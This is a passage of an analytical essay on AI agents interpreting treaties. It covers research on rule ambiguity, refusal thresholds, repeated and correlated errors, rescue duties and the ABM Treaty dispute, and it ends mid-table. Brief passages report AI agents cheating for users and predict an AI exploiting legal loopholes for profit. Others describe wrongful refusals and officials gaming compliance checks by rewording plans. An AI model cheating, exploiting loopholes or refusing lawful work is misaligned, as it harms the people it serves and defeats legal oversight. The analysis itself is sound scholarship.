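Researchers have measured disagreement over the rules that developers write for AI, which are easier to experiment with than treaties. He et al. rephrased 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution as requirements, then asked five openly available models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. Hardly any treaty clause is that loose. A list of named missiles would surely produce more agreement, but "peaceful purposes" might not.

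The models also favoured certain readings without being told to. Where a broad and a narrow reading led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended towards the broad one, though for a few rules most preferred the narrow one. In a treaty, reading a prohibition broadly leads to false refusals, and reading an exception broadly leads to missed breaches. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers told every model to use the same strategy, taken from the maxims that American lawyers apply to statutes. This usually reduced disagreement, though how well each strategy worked depended on the rule. The result gives some support to having both sides' agents follow a common method such as the Vienna rules.

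Rules can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write more than 400,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They gave these requests to twelve leading models of the time and scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured a value. In a filtered set of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

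The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of the company's Model Spec. All five broke the Spec in 0.7 percent of cases where they answered alike, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they differed most. If a rule is clear, at least one of several very different answers should comply with it, so the researchers took these failures as a sign of faults in the text. They often found a direct contradiction. For example, models had to assume that users mean well and also withhold dangerous information, so a model could break the Spec either by answering or by refusing.

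Three other models judged the responses in this test, and they disagreed too. One flagged 48 percent of responses as problematic and the others about 36 percent. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the course because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The researchers concluded that most such splits came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from carelessness. They had designed their requests to provoke conflict, so the figures do not measure how often such problems arise in ordinary work. The disagreement does suggest that one AI system is a poor judge of how another interprets an unclear rule.

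### Finding the unclear clauses before signing

Negotiators would benefit from knowing which clauses their agents will dispute. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases. Each rater decides whether the rule permits an act and, separately, whether it prohibits it, and the researchers average the two answers. If *x* is the average verdict of all the raters, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden, then the disagreement on that case is

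4*x*(1 − *x*)

If 24 of 30 raters think a treaty permits a seabed survey and six think it forbids it, *x* is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.64. The disagreement is 1 if the raters split evenly or are all undecided. The rule's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

To test the method, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. Thirty Americans, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. Language models playing different stakeholders then rated the same policies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. This is moderate agreement, and the test covered only one subject area.

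Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well. The researchers built a set of policies in which decisive wording hid real disagreement and loose wording did not, and the direct ratings ranked these in nearly the reverse of the correct order. An agent told to hold back whenever a treaty is ambiguous could make the same mistake. If it judges ambiguity by how vague a clause sounds, it may hesitate over harmless generalities and miss a firm phrase that the two governments understand differently. It would do better to apply the clause to several cases from both governments' points of view.

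The study also found that more ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups in four online public consultations, contrary to the common belief that vague wording helps people to agree. Diplomats may be different, since they negotiate on behalf of governments and can gain from postponing a dispute.

### How much rewriting helps

He and colleagues also tried to remove disagreement by changing the rules. They took a single model and had it judge each conversation under twelve strategies of interpretation, in effect creating twelve readers. They measured disagreement by entropy,

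*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of readers who reach each verdict. *D* is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A second model rewrote the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, and the researchers tested the new versions on 5,000 conversations. The table shortens the wording of the rules.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | *D* before | *D* after |
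|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
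| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 percent. The highest starting score, 0.413, is about what would result if one of the twelve dissented in every conversation. After the rewrite, that rule's score was what would result if one of them dissented in about one conversation in twelve.

Some of this gain came from making the rules less demanding. The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain, which is easier to apply because most conversations have nothing to do with it. For example, it is unclear whether a soup recipe "opposes" torture, but it clearly does not condone it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning, though governments might well see one. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect their rules and also to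 "ensure respect" for them, and deleting the second duty would be a major amendment. The gain from the last two rewrites is harder to explain, since "prioritise" is no more exact than "minimise". It may partly reflect how this particular model responds to the word. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still means what its authors intended.

That experiment dealt with one rule at a time, but a treaty contains many. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 scenarios with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged responses against each rule separately, then against the whole set at once. A response that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so the two methods should agree. They conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with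 two rules and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. The models were nearly always more lenient when they judged the rules together. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. One model found this a clear breach of the rule on medical and other regulated advice when it applied that rule alone, but found no major violation when it applied the whole set.

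It is unclear which verdict was better. Lawyers read a clause in the context of the whole treaty, so a more lenient reading in context can be correct. Checking each rule separately also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, will wrongly flag at least one of 57 rules in about 44 percent of scenarios. The study had no answer key to separate such errors from real leniency. Either way, an agent that checks a long treaty clause by clause will probably refuse more often than one that reads it as a whole, so two states that choose different methods will get different behaviour from the same text.

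Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Further training cut one model's rate of conflict from 71 to 38 percent. For the third remedy, one AI system repeatedly rewrote the rules while another searched for scenarios that the new version left unclear. The two best results removed the conflict in 18 and 21 percent of scenarios, and each introduced a new conflict in 4 percent.

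Both rewritten sets ranked some rules above others and added exemptions. A developer can adopt such changes on its own, after having someone check them as the researchers advise, but two states would have to negotiate which of their obligations take priority.

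## Refusing when the law is uncertain

Better drafting leaves fewer doubtful cases, but an agent will still meet some, and it must then act or refuse without knowing whether the action is a breach. It could mistakenly commit a breach or refuse a lawful action. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, compares these two mistakes by how likely each is and how bad it would be.

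### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an action breaches the treaty, C_r the cost of a false refusal and C_b the cost of a missed breach. Acting is a mistake only if the action is a breach, so its expected cost is *p* × C_b. Refusing is a mistake only if the action is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_r. The agent should refuse when

*p* × C_b > (1 − *p*) × C_r

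which rearranges to

*p* > C_r ÷ (C_r + C_b)

In the earlier example of the criminal gang's rented server, the parties accepted a 10 percent risk of breach. That threshold is right if a breach costs nine times as much as a false refusal, say $9 million against $1 million. Negotiators who can't agree on costs can start from a proposed threshold, calculate the cost ratio it implies, and ask whether they believe that ratio.

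The threshold is very low when a breach would be severe. Suppose the treaty also protects each side's missile-warning network, and an agent wants to probe a foreign server that has a 1 percent chance of belonging to one. Skipping the probe loses intelligence worth 1 million dollars. Disrupting a warning network could start a war, and the parties put the cost of a disruption at 10 billion dollars. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01 percent. The expected cost is 100 million dollars for acting and 0.99 million for refusing, so the agent should refuse even though it is 99 percent sure the probe is lawful.

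*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the best-known rule of this kind needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the first problem smaller by pointing out that a system only has to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on. That may be manageable when the threshold is 10 percent, but hardly anyone could tell a 0.005 percent risk of misreading a treaty from a 0.05 percent one. For the gravest breaches, the parties would do better to list the protected systems and forbid their agents to touch anything that might be one of them.

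The parties must also decide whose losses count. A false refusal mainly hurts the agent's own government, while a breach mainly hurts the neighbour. If only 2 million of the 9 million dollars lost in a breach falls on the agent's own side, a government that counts only its own losses will set the threshold at 33 percent instead of 10. The parties therefore have good reason to set it jointly, either in the treaty or, as *Treaty-Following AI* also suggests, through the rulings of an arbitral body.

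### When breaches are rare

An agent's legal check will sometimes be wrong, and when breaches are rare, most of the actions the agent refuses will be lawful, even if the check is good. Researchers have measured how often real models make legal errors, but this example uses round numbers for illustration. Suppose an agent plans 100,000 actions, of which 100 are breaches. The check catches 95 percent of the breaches and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the lawful actions, and the agent refuses whenever there is an alarm.

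| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

An alarm raises the probability of a breach from 0.1 percent to 1.9 percent, well below the 10 percent threshold for refusing at those stakes, so the agent should not refuse on an alarm alone. If it did, false refusals would cost about 5 billion dollars, while correct refusals would prevent breaches that would have cost 855 million. Refusing on every alarm saves money only if a breach costs more than about 53 times as much as a false refusal.

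If breaches are as rare as defenders of treaty-following AI expect, agents will miss few of them, but officials will see more than 50 mistaken refusals for every justified one and may want to switch the check off.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would clear all but about 250 of the false alarms and confirm about 90 of the breaches. More than a quarter of the refusals would then be correct. The remaining mistakes would cost about $340 million, compared with $900 million if the agent never refused.

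### Error rates without an agreed answer

These figures assume that exactly 100 of the actions are breaches, but in the penumbra the law may not settle how many are. Suppose 1,000 of the actions counted as lawful affect firms like the hospital's billing company, and are lawful only if "critical infrastructure" is read narrowly. The check stops 5 percent of them, or 50. A judge who reads the term broadly would count 1,100 breaches, of which the agent stopped 145. By that judge's standard, the same behaviour has a detection rate of 13 percent instead of 95.

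When it is unclear whether a legal term applies, an error rate measures how often the agent disagrees with a chosen judge, and anyone who publishes the rate should name the judge. The rate is evidence of error only if such cases have right answers, as Dworkin held.

The probability in the formula also needs a stated meaning. "A 15 percent risk of breach" could mean that 15 percent of competent lawyers would find a breach, that the agent is 85 percent confident in its own reading, or that a named tribunal has a 15 percent chance of finding a breach. The last meaning is the easiest to test. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an arbitral body could rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. The parties could then check whether the body finds a breach in about 15 percent of the cases the agent rated at 15 percent.

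O'Keefe and colleagues note that an agent predicting a tribunal's ruling should not count its own ability to bribe a judge, hide evidence or talk a president into granting a pardon, since none of these affects whether the act is lawful. They compare the agent to an American federal court applying state law, which has to guess how the state's highest court would rule. The federal court can't properly base its guess on one of the state judges being easy to bribe. Under a treaty, an agent should also ignore the chance that the other state never finds out about the act, or that no court has jurisdiction. It should predict what the tribunal would decide if it heard the case with all the facts.

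Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that suits their client, which may not be the best reading. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible. In the server example, the narrow reading makes the attack lawful, and it is certainly defensible, since the agent itself gave it a probability of 70 percent. If the treaty sets a threshold for acceptable risk but lets each agent act on any defensible reading, the threshold will restrain almost no agents.

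### Steering towards the unclear cases

Officials can deliberately give an agent doubtful cases. An official who knows that the agent refuses at a 10 percent risk of breach can order ten operations that each carry a 9 percent risk, and the agent will refuse none of them. If the doubts are unrelated, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one operation is a breach. If all ten depend on the same doubtful word, there is a 9 percent chance that all ten are breaches.

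Officials can also keep revising a refused plan until a version passes. If the check misses 5 percent of breaches and its errors are independent, someone who submits 20 versions of an unlawful plan has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. The same thing can happen without bad intent when an agent drafts many plans and keeps whichever one passes.

*Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people got AI agents to cheat for them without spelling out what to do, and in which machines complied with such requests much more often than people did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find novel hacks, some beyond human comprehension. The paper argues that threatening sanctions would not prevent this, and nobody yet knows whether researchers can build agents that regard the law as binding on them.

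The parties could limit steering by giving each government a total allowance of risk. With an allowance of 30 percentage points a month, a government's agents could run three operations with a 9 percent risk each, but not a fourth. All of its agents would have to share the allowance, and they would need a shared record of refused plans so that reworded versions got closer scrutiny. The government could still sometimes act in doubtful areas, which is not always an abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues think that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and a government that sincerely holds the narrow reading may want to act on it openly.

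### One misreading, many copies

A government that runs 1,000 copies of an agent may face the same doubtful question about a treaty term 1,000 times in a night. If each copy independently had a 5 percent chance of misreading the term, about 50 would get it wrong. If the copies all read it the same way, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 get it wrong, and otherwise none do. The average number of mistakes is 50 in both cases, but a neighbouring state that would tolerate 50 scattered incidents might treat 1,000 as an attack. A missed breach therefore does more harm when many copies make the same mistake together, which is a reason to give them a lower threshold for refusing.

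Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies of a model share their mistakes. They had AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *N* agents are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Among copies of one small open model, ρ was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy. Between different families of models, ρ was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations, so the exact figures may not apply to treaty law.

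The second check described earlier would be of little use if the second model made the same mistakes as the first. A copy of the same model would probably repeat most of the 4,995 false alarms. A model from another developer should do better, but perhaps not by much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes would also harm outsiders who deal with the agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that when many decision-makers use one model, a person rejected by one gains little by trying the others. A relief organisation whose medical cargo resembles a banned shipment, for example, could be wrongly refused at every port.

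A shared mistake is harder to identify when nobody agrees on the right answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on the choice of models and questions. If 1,000 copies of a model all decide that a drifting glider is not a "vessel", they may share an error or a reasonable view.

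AI agents' conduct could change the law. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents' recorded decisions, perhaps hundreds of thousands per agent each year, might count as state practice, though they acknowledge that this is contentious. If two treaty parties' agents ran on the same model and neither government objected, a shared misreading of the treaty could become subsequent practice and so count as evidence that the reading was correct.

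One correction can reach all copies of an AI agent at once, which is an advantage. But a mistaken ruling would spread just as fast, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing such agents should go first to a panel of randomly chosen judges. That would prevent any single judge from redirecting every agent in the country.

### When refusing is the breach

Some treaties require action, so an agent that refuses to act may break the law. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges every state to require the masters of its ships to help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. Masters who learn that people are in distress must go to their rescue "with all possible speed", as far as this "may reasonably be expected" of them. They need not put their own ship, crew or passengers in serious danger. In 2011 an inflatable boat with 72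 people aboard drifted in the Mediterranean for about two weeks. A military helicopter and a large military ship came close, but nobody rescued the passengers, and more than 60 died.

Suppose an uncrewed supply ship receives a distress call from inside the closed bay. Its agent sees a 30 percent chance that entering would breach the closure and a 90 percent chance that staying out would breach the duty to rescue. If *s* is the probability that staying out is a breach and C_s is the cost of that breach, the agent should enter when

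*p* × C_b < *s* × C_s

With these figures, it should enter unless breaching the closure is more than three times as serious as leaving people to drown. A default of holding back when in doubt would be wrong here.

The duty to rescue also has borderline cases. In *(No) Help in Sight?*, Halog gives the example of a ship several days away from people in distress. Nobody can reasonably expect it to go if other ships are much closer, but they might if it were the only ship available. An agent must therefore find out where the other ships are and whether they are responding before it can apply the rule.

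Some writers argue that the law can expect little of uncrewed ships, because nobody is on board to carry out a rescue. Halog replies that states must prepare in advance, and that designers could give such ships equipment for climbing aboard and a space with food and water. The same reasoning might apply to software. A state that deploys an agent that can only stop may have failed in its duty before any distress call arrives.

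The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has taken a similar view. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that an IMO committee decided that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous ships that has a chapter on search and rescue. Friedman (2026) explains in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code is not yet mandatory and does not cover warships. Friedman also notes that the code requires human oversight of ships it defines as able to operate without human involvement.

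### Asking, narrowing, delaying and referring

An agent can often do better than a yes or no by asking for a missing fact, narrowing the action, waiting, or referring the decision to a human. The table applies each option to the gang's server, which the hospital's billing firm also uses.

| Option | What the agent does | Cost when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Finds out whether the hospital can work without its billing system | The gang keeps operating until the reply comes, and the question may alert it |
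| Narrow | Stops the gang's program and leaves the rest of the server running | The weaker attack may fail, or a hurried one may hit the billing firm anyway |
| Delay | Waits until the billing firm has finished the night's printing | The gang does more damage and may move to another server |
| Refer | Sends the plan and the competing readings to a government lawyer | The lawyer may be unavailable, or may approve the plan without studying it |

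Asking for more information removes doubt about the facts but not about what a term means. The agent originally put the risk of breach at 15 percent. If the hospital can manage without the billing system, the risk falls to 10 percent, and if it cannot, the risk rises to 30 percent. The remaining 10 percent comes from the broad reading of "critical infrastructure", so no fact about the hospital will remove it. Narrowing the attack to leave the billing firm untouched can deal with this kind of doubt, because the attack is then lawful on all three readings.

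Delay is most useful when the missing information will arrive soon. *Normative active inference* (2025) describes a simulated driver that may not cross a solid line except to make way in an emergency. Until it hears a siren, it is unsure which rule applies and stays in its lane. When a siren sounds, it crosses confidently, even though other drivers honk. Delay helps much less when an agent is unsure what "vessel" means and nobody is working on the question.

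The formula can also cover asking for a ruling. Let *q* be the loss from getting a reliable answer, including the harm done while the agent waits. The agent should act if *p* is below *q* ÷ C_b, refuse if *p* is above 1 − *q* ÷ C_r, and ask for a ruling if *p* falls between the two. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives a more general version, in which the loss from passing a case on depends on the true answer.

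If a false refusal costs 1 million dollars and a missed breach costs 9 million, an answer that costs 100,000 dollars is worth getting when the risk of a breach is between about 1 and 90 percent. If waiting raises the cost of the answer to 800,000 dollars, the range shrinks to between 9 and 20 percent. At 900,000 dollars the range disappears, and the agent must again act when the risk is below 10 percent and refuse when it is above. The sceptic's premise that an agent must answer every case is therefore strong only when there is no time to ask.

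There may also be too few human reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example would take lawyers about 850 hours. If the 100,000 actions took place in one week, the government would need 21 full-time lawyers to find 95 breaches. Lawyers who see one real breach in every 54 files may soon start approving files by habit.

An agent therefore needs instructions for when no answer arrives in time. IMO's code offers a model. The form in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) requires each autonomous ship's record to list its fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and the response fixed in advance. A treaty could require the same of agents. A ship awaiting a ruling on whether it may enter the bay could relay the distress call and move to the boundary. An agent awaiting a ruling on the server could keep its access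 but change nothing, then withdraw after an hour. The two countries would have to agree on these fallbacks beforehand, because a foreign agent idle inside a server can look much like one preparing an attack.

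## Unforeseen cases and literal application

Fallbacks that two countries agree on beforehand help only in situations they were able to describe. Over the decades that a treaty lasts, other cases will arise because of new kinds of machines or unexpected events. Lawyers have several ways of dealing with such cases, and most involve looking past the literal words. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models do this less readily than human judges.

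### Reading by purpose and by analogy

A lawyer who reads by purpose looks for the answer that serves the parties' aims. Purpose is always part of the Vienna rules, but it matters more when the drafters never considered the case, because their words then give less guidance. In a bay closed to protect fish, purpose supports admitting the glider because it doesn't harm them. Purpose can also widen a ban. A robot that crawls along the seabed is hardly a "water craft", but if it tears up the spawning grounds, purpose supports keeping it out.

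Reasoning by analogy starts from a similar case that already has an answer. Suppose the two foreign ministers agreed by letter that weather buoys are not vessels. Someone applying that answer to the glider has to decide which similarities matter, because the glider drifts and takes measurements as a buoy does, but it also steers and can listen for submarines, which makes it more like a patrol boat.

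Drafters can word a treaty to allow analogy to new cases. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to ban, for five years, the launching of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The Wright brothers flew four years later, and the phrase was wide enough to cover an aeroplane.

### Change of circumstances and necessity

Sometimes a state argues that it should not have to comply with a treaty even though the words plainly cover the case. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a party withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state's own breach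 caused the change.

Suppose the sea warms and the fish leave the bay. The parties did not foresee this, and the fish may have been their whole reason for agreeing. But staying out of the bay is no harder than it was, so the obligation has not been transformed and the closure stands. A state that invokes Article 62 must also notify the other parties in writing and, unless the matter is especially urgent, give them at least three months to object. An AI agent therefore has no reason to apply the article mid-task and should treat the treaty as binding until its government has completed that procedure.

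Necessity leaves the treaty in force but excuses a particular breach. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allows this excuse only if breaking the obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency or if the obligation itself excludes the plea. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation. The Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested.

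Courts seldom accept either argument. Hungary tried both after abandoning a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the ecological dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain to be an imminent peril. It also found that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, since the treaty's clauses let the parties take account of them. Tribunals can also disagree about the same emergency. Foreign investors sued Argentina under the same investment treaty over measures it took in its financial crisis of 2001–02. One tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2005, and in 2006 another accepted it for part of the crisis.

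An agent cannot always leave necessity to diplomats, because the peril may be minutes away. Suppose a tanker is breaking up inside the closed bay, and the only tug close enough to hold it off the rocks is uncrewed and belongs to a party to the treaty. If the agent steering the tug never considers necessity, it will stay outside while oil reaches its own country's coast. If it accepts the plea too readily, its government can get a ship into the bay whenever it wants by reporting an emergency.

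A government ship carrying a dying sailor could rely on a separate excuse, distress, which covers people who break an obligation in order to save their own lives or the lives of those in their care. The rule's drafters had captains and pilots in mind, so applying it to a ship steered by software is itself an unforeseen case.

### Defences "based on other physical principles"

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty applied to new technology, and no court ever settled the matter. The treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles, to give each side less reason to build more missiles. Article V (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbids the parties to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in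 space or on mobile land platforms. Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and adds "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme whose possible weapons included lasers and particle beams in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned testing these weapons if an ABM system is defined by its function, but not if the definition is limited to the components it lists.

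The negotiators had partly foreseen the problem. On the day the leaders signed the treaty, the heads of the two delegations initialled a set of agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D concerns future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement. The statement does not specify whether either side could test such systems in the meantime.

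On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty authorised developing and testing the new weapons. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, examines the arguments for this broad reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read Article II as referring to systems that perform the stated function and currently consist of the listed components. Supporters also relied on Statement D, since there seemed little point in promising to discuss limits on weapons that the treaty already banned. They also had a practical motive. In *Weighing the Evidence*, the Heritage Foundation complained that the older, narrow reading was stopping American scientists from building on their early breakthroughs.

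Defenders of the narrow reading had several replies:

- **The wording.** As Irish points out, Article II contains no "and" between the function and the list, so Sofaer had to supply one.
- **The bargain.** John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American delegation, argued that the broad reading made the deal absurd. In 1972 the Soviet advantage lay in building existing kinds of defence in large numbers, and the American advantage lay in inventing new ones. The Soviet Union would have accepted a permanent ban on what it did well while leaving its rival free to develop and test what it did well.
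- **Statement D.** The narrow reading leaves the statement something to do. The treaty let both sides develop fixed, land-based defences at test ranges, including exotic ones, and Statement D dealt with deploying them. It also calls the future weapons "ABM systems", which fits a definition based on function.
- **Purpose and practice.** The treaty was of unlimited duration and aimed to help end the arms race, which it could hardly do if it ignored new technology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, both governments had in fact kept to the narrow reading for 15 years.

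Rhinelander also said that the Americans had insisted on "currently consisting of" to show that the definition went beyond existing technology. Irish was not persuaded, because the negotiators could easily have said so plainly. He concluded that the treaty's main text probably supported the narrow reading, but he did not have the negotiating record, which was still secret. The narrow reading also fits the presumption that the International Court of Justice later applied to "comercio", that generic terms in a permanent treaty can cover new developments.

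The Soviet military chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, called the American reinterpretation "deliberate deceit". The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports that several NATO governments objected too. Within weeks the Reagan administration compromised, holding that the broad reading was legally correct but promising to act on the narrow one. When a reporter asked whether the Soviet Union could now test such weapons as well, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, agreed that it could. In 1987 Sofaer produced another study supporting the broad reading, while Senator Sam Nunn reached the opposite conclusion, mainly from what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty.

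The Aerospace Corporation (2021) dates the Clinton administration's return to the narrow reading to 13 July 1993. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, gives 13 June 2002 as the treaty's last day in force. Bush did not need Article 62, because the treaty had its own exit clause for "extraordinary events", with six months' notice. He also did not need to settle the dispute over the narrow reading, because his planned nationwide defence used land-based interceptors and radars, which the treaty plainly prohibited on that scale.

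An instruction to read rules literally will make an agent stricter in some cases and more permissive in others. In the dispute, the government that wanted more freedom relied on a few words and an agreed statement, while the treaty's purpose supported restraint. In the example of the dying sailor, the literal wording of the ban keeps the ship out, but its purpose may allow the ship in.

The 1985 compromise suggests a better instruction. An agent scheduling American tests in 1986 would have needed two entries for a space-based laser, one recording that its government considered the test lawful and another telling it not to run the test. Two treaty parties could set up all their agents this way, so that wherever the governments disagree about a new technology, the agents follow the more restrictive reading of the treaty and neither government has to give up its legal position.

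### Language models in the judge's seat

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case and found that sympathy for the defendant influenced them. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy did not appear to affect GPT-4o's decisions, but the model followed precedent closely, much as law students had. Posner and Saran called it a formalist after prompts meant to make it decide more like a judge failed.

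GPT-4o's formalism in this experiment is not obviously a fault, because the defendant's character was legally irrelevant and the model was right in law to ignore it. But Article 31 makes a treaty's purpose part of the law that an interpreter must apply. A model could ignore sympathy for a defendant and still give a treaty's purpose its proper weight.

In a passage that Norton (2025) quotes, the researchers nevertheless call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals must think the students did too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to disregard a defendant's charm.

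The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022), an experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The judges had to choose which of two states' laws applied. Some worked under a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and others under a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

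GPT-5 followed the law in every case, compared with 52 percent for the judges. According to passages from the study quoted on Hacker News, an online forum, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. An error here means a departure from the law, but according to the study, a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives.

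Habit may explain some of the judges' answers. Klerman and Spamann, in a summary published in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would have required. An official who has administered an old treaty for years might make the same mistake after an amendment, but an agent with the current text would be less likely to.

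GPT-5's perfect score under the standard is good evidence that a model can apply a loosely worded test when the facts clearly favour one answer, but it doesn't show how well a model would handle cases in the penumbra.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, summarises an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner. Posner said that models might be formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish, and not from whatever else moved the judges. In a close case, he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". States might prefer an agent that had learned only the official story, since published reasons are the part of a decision that both sides can inspect. But Posner's objection to letting a model decide close cases would still apply.

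### When circumstances should change the result

A judge who sentences a criminal has to apply the statute and weigh the circumstances. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries to test whether models can do both. For each case, lawyers wrote three judgments. One reproduced what the court had decided, one applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one relied on legal grounds that the record did not support. A model missed a case if its own outcome was closer to either of the two faulty judgments than to the court's decision.

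The table converts the published percentages for 128 test cases into numbers of cases. The top four models are commercial, and anyone can download the other three.

| Model | Missed cases | Closest to rigid use of the statute | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
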